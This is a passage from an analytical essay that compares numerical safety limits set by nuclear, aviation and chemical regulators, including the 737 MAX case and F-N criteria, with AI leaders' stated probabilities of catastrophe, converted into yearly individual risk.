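The result depends on which accidents and reactors are counted. The record would look worse if it included smaller events, such as the partial fuel melting at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, and better if it excluded Chernobyl, whose design no Western regulator had licensed. The NRC's benchmark applies only to American plants, which have had one severe core damage accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. That is too little experience to show whether they meet the benchmark.

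Large releases have been less frequent, but the benchmark for them is stricter. Chernobyl and Fukushima work out to one large release per 10,000 reactor-years, ten times the NRC's benchmark for early releases. Fukushima may not count as "early", because the authorities evacuated most people nearby before the worst of the release. If Fukushima is excluded, the rate is five times the benchmark, although a single accident is very weak evidence about the underlying rate.

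### Britain's three bands

HSE explained Britain's limits in its report on nuclear power stations, which it revised in 1992. Apart from fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots, few British workers accepted a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000, so HSE took that as the most a worker should have to tolerate. It decided that a member of the public should face no more than a tenth of that risk from any single large plant. This set a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year, above which a risk is intolerable. The ceiling happened to match the average person's yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.

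At the other end of the scale, HSE considered a risk below one in a million a year "broadly acceptable". One in a million is about the yearly risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't cause most people to change their behaviour. HSE thought it unreasonable to require costly improvements below this level, provided that existing precautions stayed in place.

Between the two boundaries, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE traces the meaning of this duty to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, giving cost less weight as the risk grows. An operator therefore has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the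 benefit. A plant that exposed its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 20,000 would be below the upper boundary, but its operator would still be breaking the law if it skipped a cheap repair that would halve the risk.

HSE set a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, had wanted that limit for the public. HSE declined to apply it to all industrial plants, but adopted it for new nuclear stations partly because they could meet it.

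HSE also considered societal risk, which regulators of chemical plants often plot on F-N curves, graphs that show how often per year accidents of different death tolls are expected. To judge what society would tolerate, HSE looked at precautions against other disasters. After safety improvements, the industrial complex at Canvey Island on the Thames had about a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred that society would tolerate at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a major disaster when it had little choice, and that people might reasonably demand lower odds for nuclear power because they could choose to do without it.

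The 1988 edition had gone further and suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. HSE had in mind an accident that would eventually kill 100 to 1,000 people. By 1992 it thought that the risk estimates then available could not determine how many reactors the country should tolerate, and it preferred a limit for each plant.

The figure "1 in 10,000" can therefore refer to a person's risk of death under the British ceiling, or to a reactor's risk of core damage under the American benchmark. The British ceiling on a person's risk of death is 200 times the American goal for early death, but the two serve different purposes. The British boundary for broadly acceptable risk is a closer match, and it lies between the American goals for early death and cancer.

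The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has since taken over nuclear licensing from HSE, uses the same upper and lower boundaries for the public. HSE extended the three bands to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The bands are therefore a more natural model for a new technology than the NRC's targets, which depend on the physics of a particular kind of reactor.

### Which figures are binding

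Most of the well-known numbers are not legal limits:

| Figure | Status |
|---|---|
| US health goals: 0.1 percent of other risks | Goal that guides NRC staff |
| US benchmarks: core damage 1 in 10,000, large early release 1 in 100,000 | Guidance for judging rules and changes to plants |
| US radiation limit for accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand: 25 rem at set boundaries | Binding |
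| UK ceiling for the public: 1 in 10,000 | Regulator's policy when assessing plants |
| UK benchmark for new nuclear stations: 1 in 100,000 | Regulator's benchmark |
| UK duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable | Binding |

American law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which Congress left undefined. The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with detailed regulations on matters such as design and operation. In 1990 the commissioners decided not to use their numerical goals as licensing requirements because risk assessments were still too uncertain. They also noted that a sample of plants appeared to do better than the health goals required, so the lack of a binding number did not mean the rules were lax.

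The benchmarks still affect decisions. If a plant's estimated core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects that any risk-based change the owner proposes will not increase it. To order safety improvements beyond adequate protection, the NRC must show that they would bring a substantial benefit and justify their cost. It treats a reduction in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 as clearly substantial.

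NRC staff tried to make the health goals mandatory for some new reactors in a draft rule called Part 53, which they sent to the commissioners in 2023. White recounts that all four commissioners rejected the idea, partly because it would have made the rule less flexible. In March 2024 they told the staff to require a broader measure of a plant's total risk instead.

The final version of Part 53 appeared on 30 March 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes it as an alternative to the existing licensing routes. Applicants under Part 53 must use "comprehensive risk metrics", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), while the 25 rem limit remains a fixed requirement. Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear: what Part 53 previews for future rulemakings* explains that applicants propose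 these metrics and their targets. Part 53 therefore makes risk assessment central to licensing, but it does not turn the 0.1 percent goals into a universal legal limit.

The NRC's 2025 history reports that the safety goal policy had not changed since 1986. A wider overhaul followed a May 2025 executive order. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP, from its radiation rules. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the proposal would not change the specific exposure limits. A second proposal would revise licensing, safety oversight and the rules on where companies can build reactors.

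As part of the overhaul, the NRC is also reconsidering its use of the "linear no-threshold" model, which assumes that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. If analysts instead assumed that low doses do no harm, they would predict fewer cancer deaths from the same accident, and a plant could come closer to meeting the existing 0.1 percent cancer goal without becoming any safer.

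## Limits in aviation and chemical regulation

The strictest number in premise 2, one in a billion, comes from aviation. It applies to one way an aircraft's equipment can fail, so it is much narrower than a limit on plane crashes. Chemical regulators' figures look looser, but they measure risk over a lifetime or a year instead of an hour.

### The one-in-a-billion rule

US rules for large aircraft require that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a dangerous state that one or more faults produce, such as the loss of all flight controls. The FAA calls it catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire service life of every aircraft of that type. The FAA's guidance also gives a number for this and for three milder classes of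 failure:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The words are binding, but the numbers are guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that its design complies.

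The FAA traces the figure to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that British regulators assessed in the 1960s. At the time, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that system failures should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

Adding up the probability of every possible hazard to check that total turned out to be impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

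1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the same values since.

In these steps, the regulators started from the accident rate of the day and tried to stop increasingly complicated equipment from making it worse. None of the steps involved asking what risk the public would accept. The figure of one hundred conditions was a round number, and an aircraft with a thousand could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the intended total tenfold.

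A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log about 430 million hours. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a one in three chance of ever happening. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about 43 catastrophic failures. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and in practice most conditions should fall well below the limit.

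The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must assume that any one part could break on any flight, and they must provide backups or other protection. They must also check that one event, such as a fire or a burst tyre, couldn't disable both a system and its backup. A calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough to show that a design is acceptable if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

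### What the number leaves out

The calculation covers equipment failures, which the Concorde regulators blamed for only a tenth of severe accidents. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability that pilots or mechanics will make a mistake. Instead, specialists judge whether the crew would notice a warning and could respond without an excessive workload. If so, analysts may treat the correct response as certain.

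Design mistakes are also hard to express as a failure rate. Unlike simple systems, complex ones have too many possible states to test exhaustively, so for these the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding errors in the requirements, design and software. The process becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse, but it doesn't produce a probability that the software is wrong. The FAA also excludes sabotage from the external events that analysts should consider.

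These gaps make the limit a poor match for a forecast about AI as a whole, such as Amodei's. The closest aviation equivalent would be the overall accident rate, which the Concorde regulators estimated at a thousand times the limit for one failure condition.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX passed certification but still missed the limit by a wide margin. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

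On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the flight-control software MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 aboard.

Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" instead of catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit never applied to it. The limit for a major failure is about 10,000 times higher. The ban on catastrophic single failures also did not apply, so it did not rule out a design that depended on one sensor.

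The classification rested on Boeing's assumption that crews would recognise the problem and correct it immediately, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. FAA guidance allowed that assumption. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the simulation reproduced only the movement of the tail surface that MCAS controlled. A real sensor failure would also make the control column vibrate and trigger airspeed and altitude warnings, all of which would compete for the crew's attention.

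The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the automatic control and landed safely. But Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond quickly. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation and had described the result as "catastrophic".

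By the time of the second crash, the MAX had made about 650,000 flights, according to the Seattle television station KING 5. If the average flight lasted two hours, the fatal accident rate was one per 650,000 flight hours, about 1,500 times the limit of one in a billion per hour for a catastrophic failure condition. Two accidents are too few to establish a precise rate, but bad luck is a poor explanation, because at that limit the chance of even one such crash in that many flights would have been about 1 in 770.

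### What regulators did after the crashes

Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for handling the fault and told Boeing to fix the software. In December 2018, FAA staff projected that without the fix, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its 30-year life, assuming that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. The House Transportation Committee thought this assumption far too optimistic.

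The FAA let the MAX keep flying, although the crash rate it projected was about 35 times the one-in-a-billion limit, based on the earlier figure of 430 million fleet hours. FlightGlobal (2019) reports that the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, said the analysis had helped the agency decide how quickly to require a fix. Boeing said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. The FAA expected new software by July 2019, so its staff were weighing several months of exposure rather than 30 years. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft in the five months between the crashes.

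The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore a test for approving a design, and the FAA does not automatically ground an aircraft that is later found to fail it. In this case, regulators knowingly allowed a risk above their limit for a limited time while a repair was under way, and 157 more people died. This weakens the claim that aviation regulators would never knowingly allow such a risk.

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months from 13 March 2019, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. The FAA (2020) says more than 40 staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review that followed, and that the agency made every decision itself on whether the MCAS changes complied with its rules. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave pilots enough control to recover. To address the assumption that had failed, the FAA also required that safe flight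 after any foreseeable failure of the same tail surface not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

The FAA revised the underlying rules in August 2024 with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which focuses on latent failures, faults that nobody notices when they occur. Under the old rules, the FAA could certify an aircraft in which a hidden fault needed only one further failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such faults where practical and limit the danger from those that remain. The accompanying guidance also calls for manufacturers to document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, as Congress instructed in the certification reform law it passed after the MAX crashes.

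The one-in-a-billion figure remained in place after both the crashes and the revision. European regulators plan to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Regulators are therefore willing to extend this kind of limit to new technology, at least when the technology is similar to an aircraft.

### Zero risk and significant risk

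As with radiation, regulators often assume that no dose of a cancer-causing chemical is completely safe, so any limit above zero permits some harm.

Some laws set the acceptable risk at zero. The Delaney clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, bars regulators from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress later passed a matching ban for colourings. In the 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make an exception for trivial risks when it approved the dye Orange No. 17 for cosmetics and drugs, having estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed no such exception.

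Congress narrowed the clause in 1996 by moving pesticide residues to a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". The FDA still used the clause in January 2025 to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines. High doses had caused cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that, according to the FDA, does not occur in humans. Under a zero-risk rule, regulators don't have to estimate the size of a risk, but no aircraft or nuclear reactor could meet an equivalent rule.

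The Supreme Court rejected a similar approach for workplaces in 1980. Two years earlier, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene, an industrial solvent and component of petrol that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. OSHA reasoned that any exposure to a carcinogen carries some risk. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four.

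Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the justices in the majority, said that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, and that OSHA first had to show that the existing exposure posed a "significant" risk. He said a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider that significant and act to reduce it.

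The risks in Stevens's two examples differ by a factor of a million, and he left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. He also wrote that the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers. OSHA therefore had to make a case that the risk was significant, but it could rely on disputed estimates.

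In 1987, OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with numerical risk estimates to support it. By one estimate, a worker exposed at that level still has a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 100. This is also a legal limit on risk, although not one of the strictest.

### The 1989 benzene rule

The best-known American range for lifetime cancer risk is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it in 1989 to regulate benzene air pollution from industrial plants.

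The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the rules as the EPA's first attempt to satisfy a 1987 court decision. Environmental groups had sued the agency for considering industry's costs when it regulated toxic air pollution. The court told the EPA to first decide from health evidence alone what risk was acceptable. The agency could then consider cost and technical feasibility when setting a standard that provided an "ample margin of safety".

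The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) describes a two-step approach to limiting cancer risk. In the first step, the agency would normally accept a lifetime risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person living near a plant. In the second, it would try to bring the risk below about 1 in a million for as many people as possible, taking cost into account. High costs could excuse a plant from getting everyone down to 1 in a million, but they couldn't make an unacceptable risk acceptable in the first step.

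The EPA estimated the most exposed person's risk by assuming that this person breathed the highest predicted concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. Hardly anyone does this, so the true risk is probably lower than the estimate.

The EPA had considered simpler rules, including one that allowed at most one cancer case a year across the exposed population and another that capped each person's risk at 1 in a million. It decided that no single number captured everything it needed to know, including how many people were exposed and how strong the evidence was. It called 1 in 10,000 a benchmark and "not a rigid line". To check that the benchmark was reasonable, the agency had surveyed other risks in American life and found lifetime chances of early death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million.

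Plants that made ethylbenzene and styrene, which are used in plastics, show how the two steps worked. Their most exposed neighbour had an estimated lifetime cancer risk of 2 in 100,000, and the plants together would cause about one cancer case every 300 years, so the EPA readily judged the risk acceptable in the first step. In the second, it required no further controls because they would have cost about $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1 percent. It did order improvements to benzene storage tanks, which lowered the highest individual risk, estimated at between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000, to about 3 in 100,000.

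When the EPA (1988) proposed the framework, it said the approach would not apply to its other programmes. But the agency later adopted the same numerical range for cleaning up contaminated land, and Congress kept the benzene approach when it rewrote the air pollution law in 1990. Regulators now start by requiring the pollution controls that the best-performing plants have achieved. As the National Academies explain, the EPA must then assess the remaining risk and tighten the standards if people still lack an ample margin of safety.

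A standard can also be adopted without taking full effect. In July 2025, President Trump gave a group of chemical plants two more years to comply with parts of a 2024 rule on toxic emissions. The EPA had based the rule partly on this kind of risk review.

### Limits for major accidents

Cancer limits cover long-term exposure. A refinery or chlorine store could also kill many people in a single accident, and regulators in the Netherlands and Britain have set separate criteria for such accidents.

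Regulators map individual risk using contours, which join places where a person would face the same yearly risk from a chemical site. The Dutch calculate the chance that an accident would kill someone who stayed in one place all year without protection. They do not allow homes, schools or hospitals where that chance exceeds one in a million per year.

Britain's HSE uses risk contours at 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million per year when it advises councils on new buildings near hazardous sites. The contours show the chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or poison, which would seriously injure some people and kill the most vulnerable. HSE may accept a small workplace in a zone where it would advise against a school. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities also face stricter limits where their risks reach schools, hospitals and prisons.

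Contours don't depend on how many people are inside them. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a Dutch engineering textbook, illustrates the general point with a car whose technical faults kill an average of one person a year for every 100,000 cars. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the faults will kill someone about once a century. If it sells 10 million, they will kill about 100 people a year, although each driver's risk is the same.

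Regulators use F-N curves to assess the danger to groups. To plot one, analysts list every accident they can foresee at a site, with its yearly frequency and likely death toll. For each number of deaths N, they add up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill at least that many people. For example, a site might have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 20 people and a 1 in a million chance of one that kills 200. Its curve would show a frequency of 1.01 in 10,000 at N = 10 and 1 in a million at N = 100. Regulators then compare the curve with a criterion line.

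The traditional Dutch line follows the formula F = 0.001/N², starting at ten deaths. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives a single point instead, classing an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. Analysts often extend this point into a line on which the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch line, per year | British line, per year |
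|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and 10,000 at 1,000 deaths, partly because they have different purposes. The British line marks the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and operators below it must still reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The Dutch line was a guide value that local authorities could exceed if they justified the decision.

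The lines also have different slopes. On the Dutch line, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less likely. The first factor of ten offsets the higher death toll. An accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years and one that kills 100 people once in a million years both cause an average of one death every 10,000 years. The Dutch line requires the second accident to be ten times rarer still. The extra factor of ten reflects the aversion to large accidents that HSE also observed.

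Some people object to the additional factor because it can favour spending on rare disasters over measures that would save more lives on average. The Dutch government hasn't applied it consistently. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis on industrial and flood safety, points out that the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences give each death the same weight, regardless of how many people die at once. It also argues that pressing for uniform limits on societal risk confuses fairness with efficiency.

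The choice of slope matters a great deal for anyone who extends these lines to human extinction from AI, but the evidence behind them concerns events that kill tens, hundreds or thousands of people.

The Dutch line has also had a smaller official role since a new planning law took effect in January 2024. Local authorities now work mainly with "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could harm people even indoors. The individual limit of one in a million remains.

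### Per hour, per lifetime and per site

To make these limits comparable, the table converts them to yearly figures, assuming that an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and a lifetime lasts 70 years.

| Limit | As regulators state it | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 in a million per aircraft |
| All aircraft system failures, Concorde-era target | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 3 in 10,000 per aircraft |
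| EPA benchmark for the most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1.4 in a million per person |
| EPA goal for as many people as possible | 1 in a million per lifetime | 1.4 in 100 million per person |
| Dutch limit for homes near hazardous sites | 1 in a million per year | 1 in a million per person |
| Dutch line for 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 10 million per site |

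Measured per machine per year, aviation's limits no longer look uniquely strict. The limit for a single failure condition appears 100,000 times tighter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but on this basis it is only about 30 times tighter. The target for all of an aircraft's systems together is three times looser than the NRC's benchmark, although core damage does not necessarily kill anyone.

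The limits are more alike when expressed as the yearly risk to one person. At the Concorde-era target, a passenger who flies 20 hours a year would face a yearly risk of about 2 in a million from system failures. That is close to the EPA's benchmark, the Dutch limit for homes and the British boundary for broadly acceptable risk, which are all between 1 and 1.4 in a million per year. The EPA counts cancer cases and the others count deaths, but one in a million per year is a fairer summary of how these regulators protect individuals than one in a billion.

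Most of these limits do not cap the total risk from an industry. A country with 1,000 chemical sites, each exactly at the Dutch limit, would have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that killed at least 100 people. If it built another 1,000 such sites, the chance would double without any site exceeding the limit.

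## Putting the two sets of numbers in the same units

Regulators' limits on individual risk convert easily into a chance of death per person per year. The AI leaders' estimates are harder to convert, because most have no time span and some include outcomes that many people would survive. Converting them requires assuming a time span and the share of people who would die, and the size of the gap between the estimates and the limits depends on both assumptions.

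### From a stated probability to a yearly risk

A 10 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years leaves a 90 percent chance of avoiding it. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding it in any one year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05 percent. For any stated probability P over n years:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

If the catastrophe kills everyone, its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. The table compares the results with Britain's two risk boundaries for members of the public.

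| Stated probability | Time span | Yearly risk | Multiple of the ceiling (1 in 10,000) | Multiple of the broadly acceptable level (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 105 | 10,500 |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 280 | 28,000 |
| 10% | 50 years | 0.21% | 21 | 2,100 |
| 25% | 50 years | 0.57% | 57 | 5,700 |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.11% | 11 | 1,100 |
| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 29 | 2,900 |

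The first row is the closest to an actual statement, since Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 percent. Dario Amodei gave no time span for his 25 percent, so every row that uses it is hypothetical.

HSE puts a person's yearly risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100. By Hubinger's estimate, AI would roughly double that risk. The added risk would be about ten times the 1 in 1,000 per year that HSE considers the most a worker should tolerate. A 10 percent chance of extinction, even spread over a century, adds about 1 in 1,000 to each person's yearly risk. TU Delft calculates that this much added risk, faced throughout life, shortens life expectancy by about three years, while the Dutch limit of one in a million shortens it by roughly a day.

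Spreading the risk over more years narrows the gap, but a 10 percent risk falls to the British ceiling only over about 1,050 years, and a 25 percent risk only over about 2,900.

The formula also spreads the risk evenly across the years, which is probably wrong for AI. Hubinger considers current models low-risk and worries about superintelligence, so most of his 10 percent presumably applies to the years after someone builds it. If all of it fell within two years, the risk would be about 5 percent a year. Regulators differ on how much a short exposure matters. HSE expects a machine to have a guard even if people use it only briefly, whereas the FAA considered the short wait for a software fix when it let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying.

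### If only part of the estimate is deadly

Amodei's 25 percent covers futures that go "really, really badly", and people could survive many of these. The next table shows how far each estimate exceeds the British ceiling if only part of the probability is for outcomes that kill everyone.

| Stated probability and time span | All of it deadly | A tenth deadly | A hundredth deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
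| 10% over 10 years | 105 times | 10 times | 1 time |
| 25% over 10 years | 280 times | 25 times | 2.5 times |
| 10% over 50 years | 21 times | 2 times | 0.2 times |
| 25% over 50 years | 57 times | 5 times | 0.5 times |

Almost the same figures apply to a catastrophe that would kill a tenth or a hundredth of humanity, if everyone were equally likely to die.

A stated 25 percent chance of catastrophe can therefore imply an individual risk below the British ceiling, if the person stating it thinks that 99 percent of bad AI futures would kill nobody and has the next fifty years in mind. The risk would still be 50 times the broadly acceptable level, so the ALARP duty would apply.

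Some estimates may also be conditional on companies building artificial general intelligence. In an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), Stuart Russell described the companies' percentages as the chance of extinction if they succeed in building it. He put the chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before the investment bubble bursts at about 25 percent. If the percentages are conditional in this way, multiplying them by 25 percent reduces 10 percent to 2.5 percent and 25 percent to about 6 percent, or 25 to 64 times the British ceiling over ten years. These figures are probably too low on Russell's assumptions, because a company could still succeed after the bubble burst. Hubinger's estimate needs no such adjustment, because Axios reported it as the odds of extinction within the decade, which already allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence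 by then.

### Russell's limit for extinction

Russell starts from a figure of one in ten million for a meltdown. His limits for extinction are 10 to 100 times stricter, at one in 100 million to one in a billion per year. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent per year, which is one million to ten million times those limits.

Russell's starting point is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, and 100 times stricter than its benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. He has also described the extinction limit as a nuclear standard. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes him asking companies for proof that they can cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". That limit is 10,000 times stricter than the core damage benchmark.

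Russell's limit on the risk of extinction is at most 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. This is surprisingly lenient, because extinction would kill eight million times as many people as a reactor accident with 1,000 deaths.

Correcting only the starting point loosens the limit. If extinction had to be 10 to 100 times less likely than a large early release, the limit would be between one in a million and one in ten million per year, and a 10 percent risk over ten years would be 10,000 to 100,000 times too high. The limit would be far stricter if it were scaled in proportion to the number of deaths: if a release that killed 1,000 people were tolerable once in 100,000 years, extinction would be tolerable about once in 800 billion years.

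In his testimony for the Musk lawsuit, Russell also gave a justification that doesn't depend on what nuclear regulators require. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that the risk from AI should be comparable to, or lower than, "the background risk that we face from asteroids and so on".

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, calls this kind of reasoning the "asteroid test" in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for some chance that humanity would survive, he puts the natural extinction risk between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year, the same range as Russell's limits.

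Kent reports that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable, but he rejects it. He points out that nearly everyone alive today will die within 120 years anyway, and that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. He also notes that humanity may be able to deflect asteroids, in which case the risk they pose isn't a fixed background that people have to accept.

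By January 2026, Russell was telling Handelsblatt that the acceptable level for human extinction would presumably be "zero". That view is compatible with HSE's statement that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". But a developer couldn't show that it had met a limit of zero, and applying that limit to every source of extinction risk would make the asteroid test pointless.

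### Extending the F-N lines to eight billion deaths

F-N criteria set the permitted frequency of an accident (F) according to its death toll (N), so they seem to offer a less arbitrary way to derive an extinction limit. The British line is F = 0.01/N, and the Dutch line is F = 0.001/N².

| Line | Highest frequency at 8 billion deaths | How far a yearly risk of 1.05% exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| British slope | About 1 in 10^12 (a trillion) per year | About 8 billion times |
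| Dutch slope | About 1 in 10^23 per year | Almost 10^21 times |

The slope largely determines these results. The Dutch line is 100 times stricter than the British one at ten deaths and 80 billion times stricter at eight billion. Applied to extinction, the Dutch line would limit the average toll to one death every eight trillion years, or hundreds of times the age of the universe, which nobody had in mind when choosing the slope.

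HSE based its criterion on the industrial complex at Canvey Island, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying it to extinction is a much greater extrapolation, since extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the 50 in HSE's criterion.

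The height of the Dutch line is also specific to chemical sites. TU Delft describes a method that divides a national risk allowance among the sites where an activity happens. The Dutch constant of 0.001 corresponds to about 1,000 chemical sites. With only one site, the constant would be 1, and the limit would be 1,000 times looser. It isn't clear what would count as a site for AI. It could be a company, a model or, since humanity can go extinct only once, the whole industry.

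Even for chemical plants, the British criterion is less binding than its precise number makes it seem. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard sites, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks. Extinction risk is never purely societal, because it also threatens each person individually, so the comparison with individual risk limits is more reliable. That comparison needs no extrapolation to eight billion deaths, but it ignores whatever makes extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths.

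### The Trinity test

People have occasionally had to judge a possible risk to all of humanity directly. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*). The main concern was that a bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the heat from fusion could then spread the reaction around the world.

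To find out whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, physicists compared the energy fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues found that the losses always outweighed the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes the report's conclusion that reaching the necessary temperature would require bombs much larger than any then under consideration, and that even those would not start a chain reaction in air.

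The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, and the report came out a year later. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem at Los Alamos, says in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that the answer had been "absolutely clear" before the test. Wiescher and Langanke are less categorical, writing that ignition "could not be deemed impossible". The 1946 report acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than its analysis covered, and recommended further work. It did not quantify that probability.

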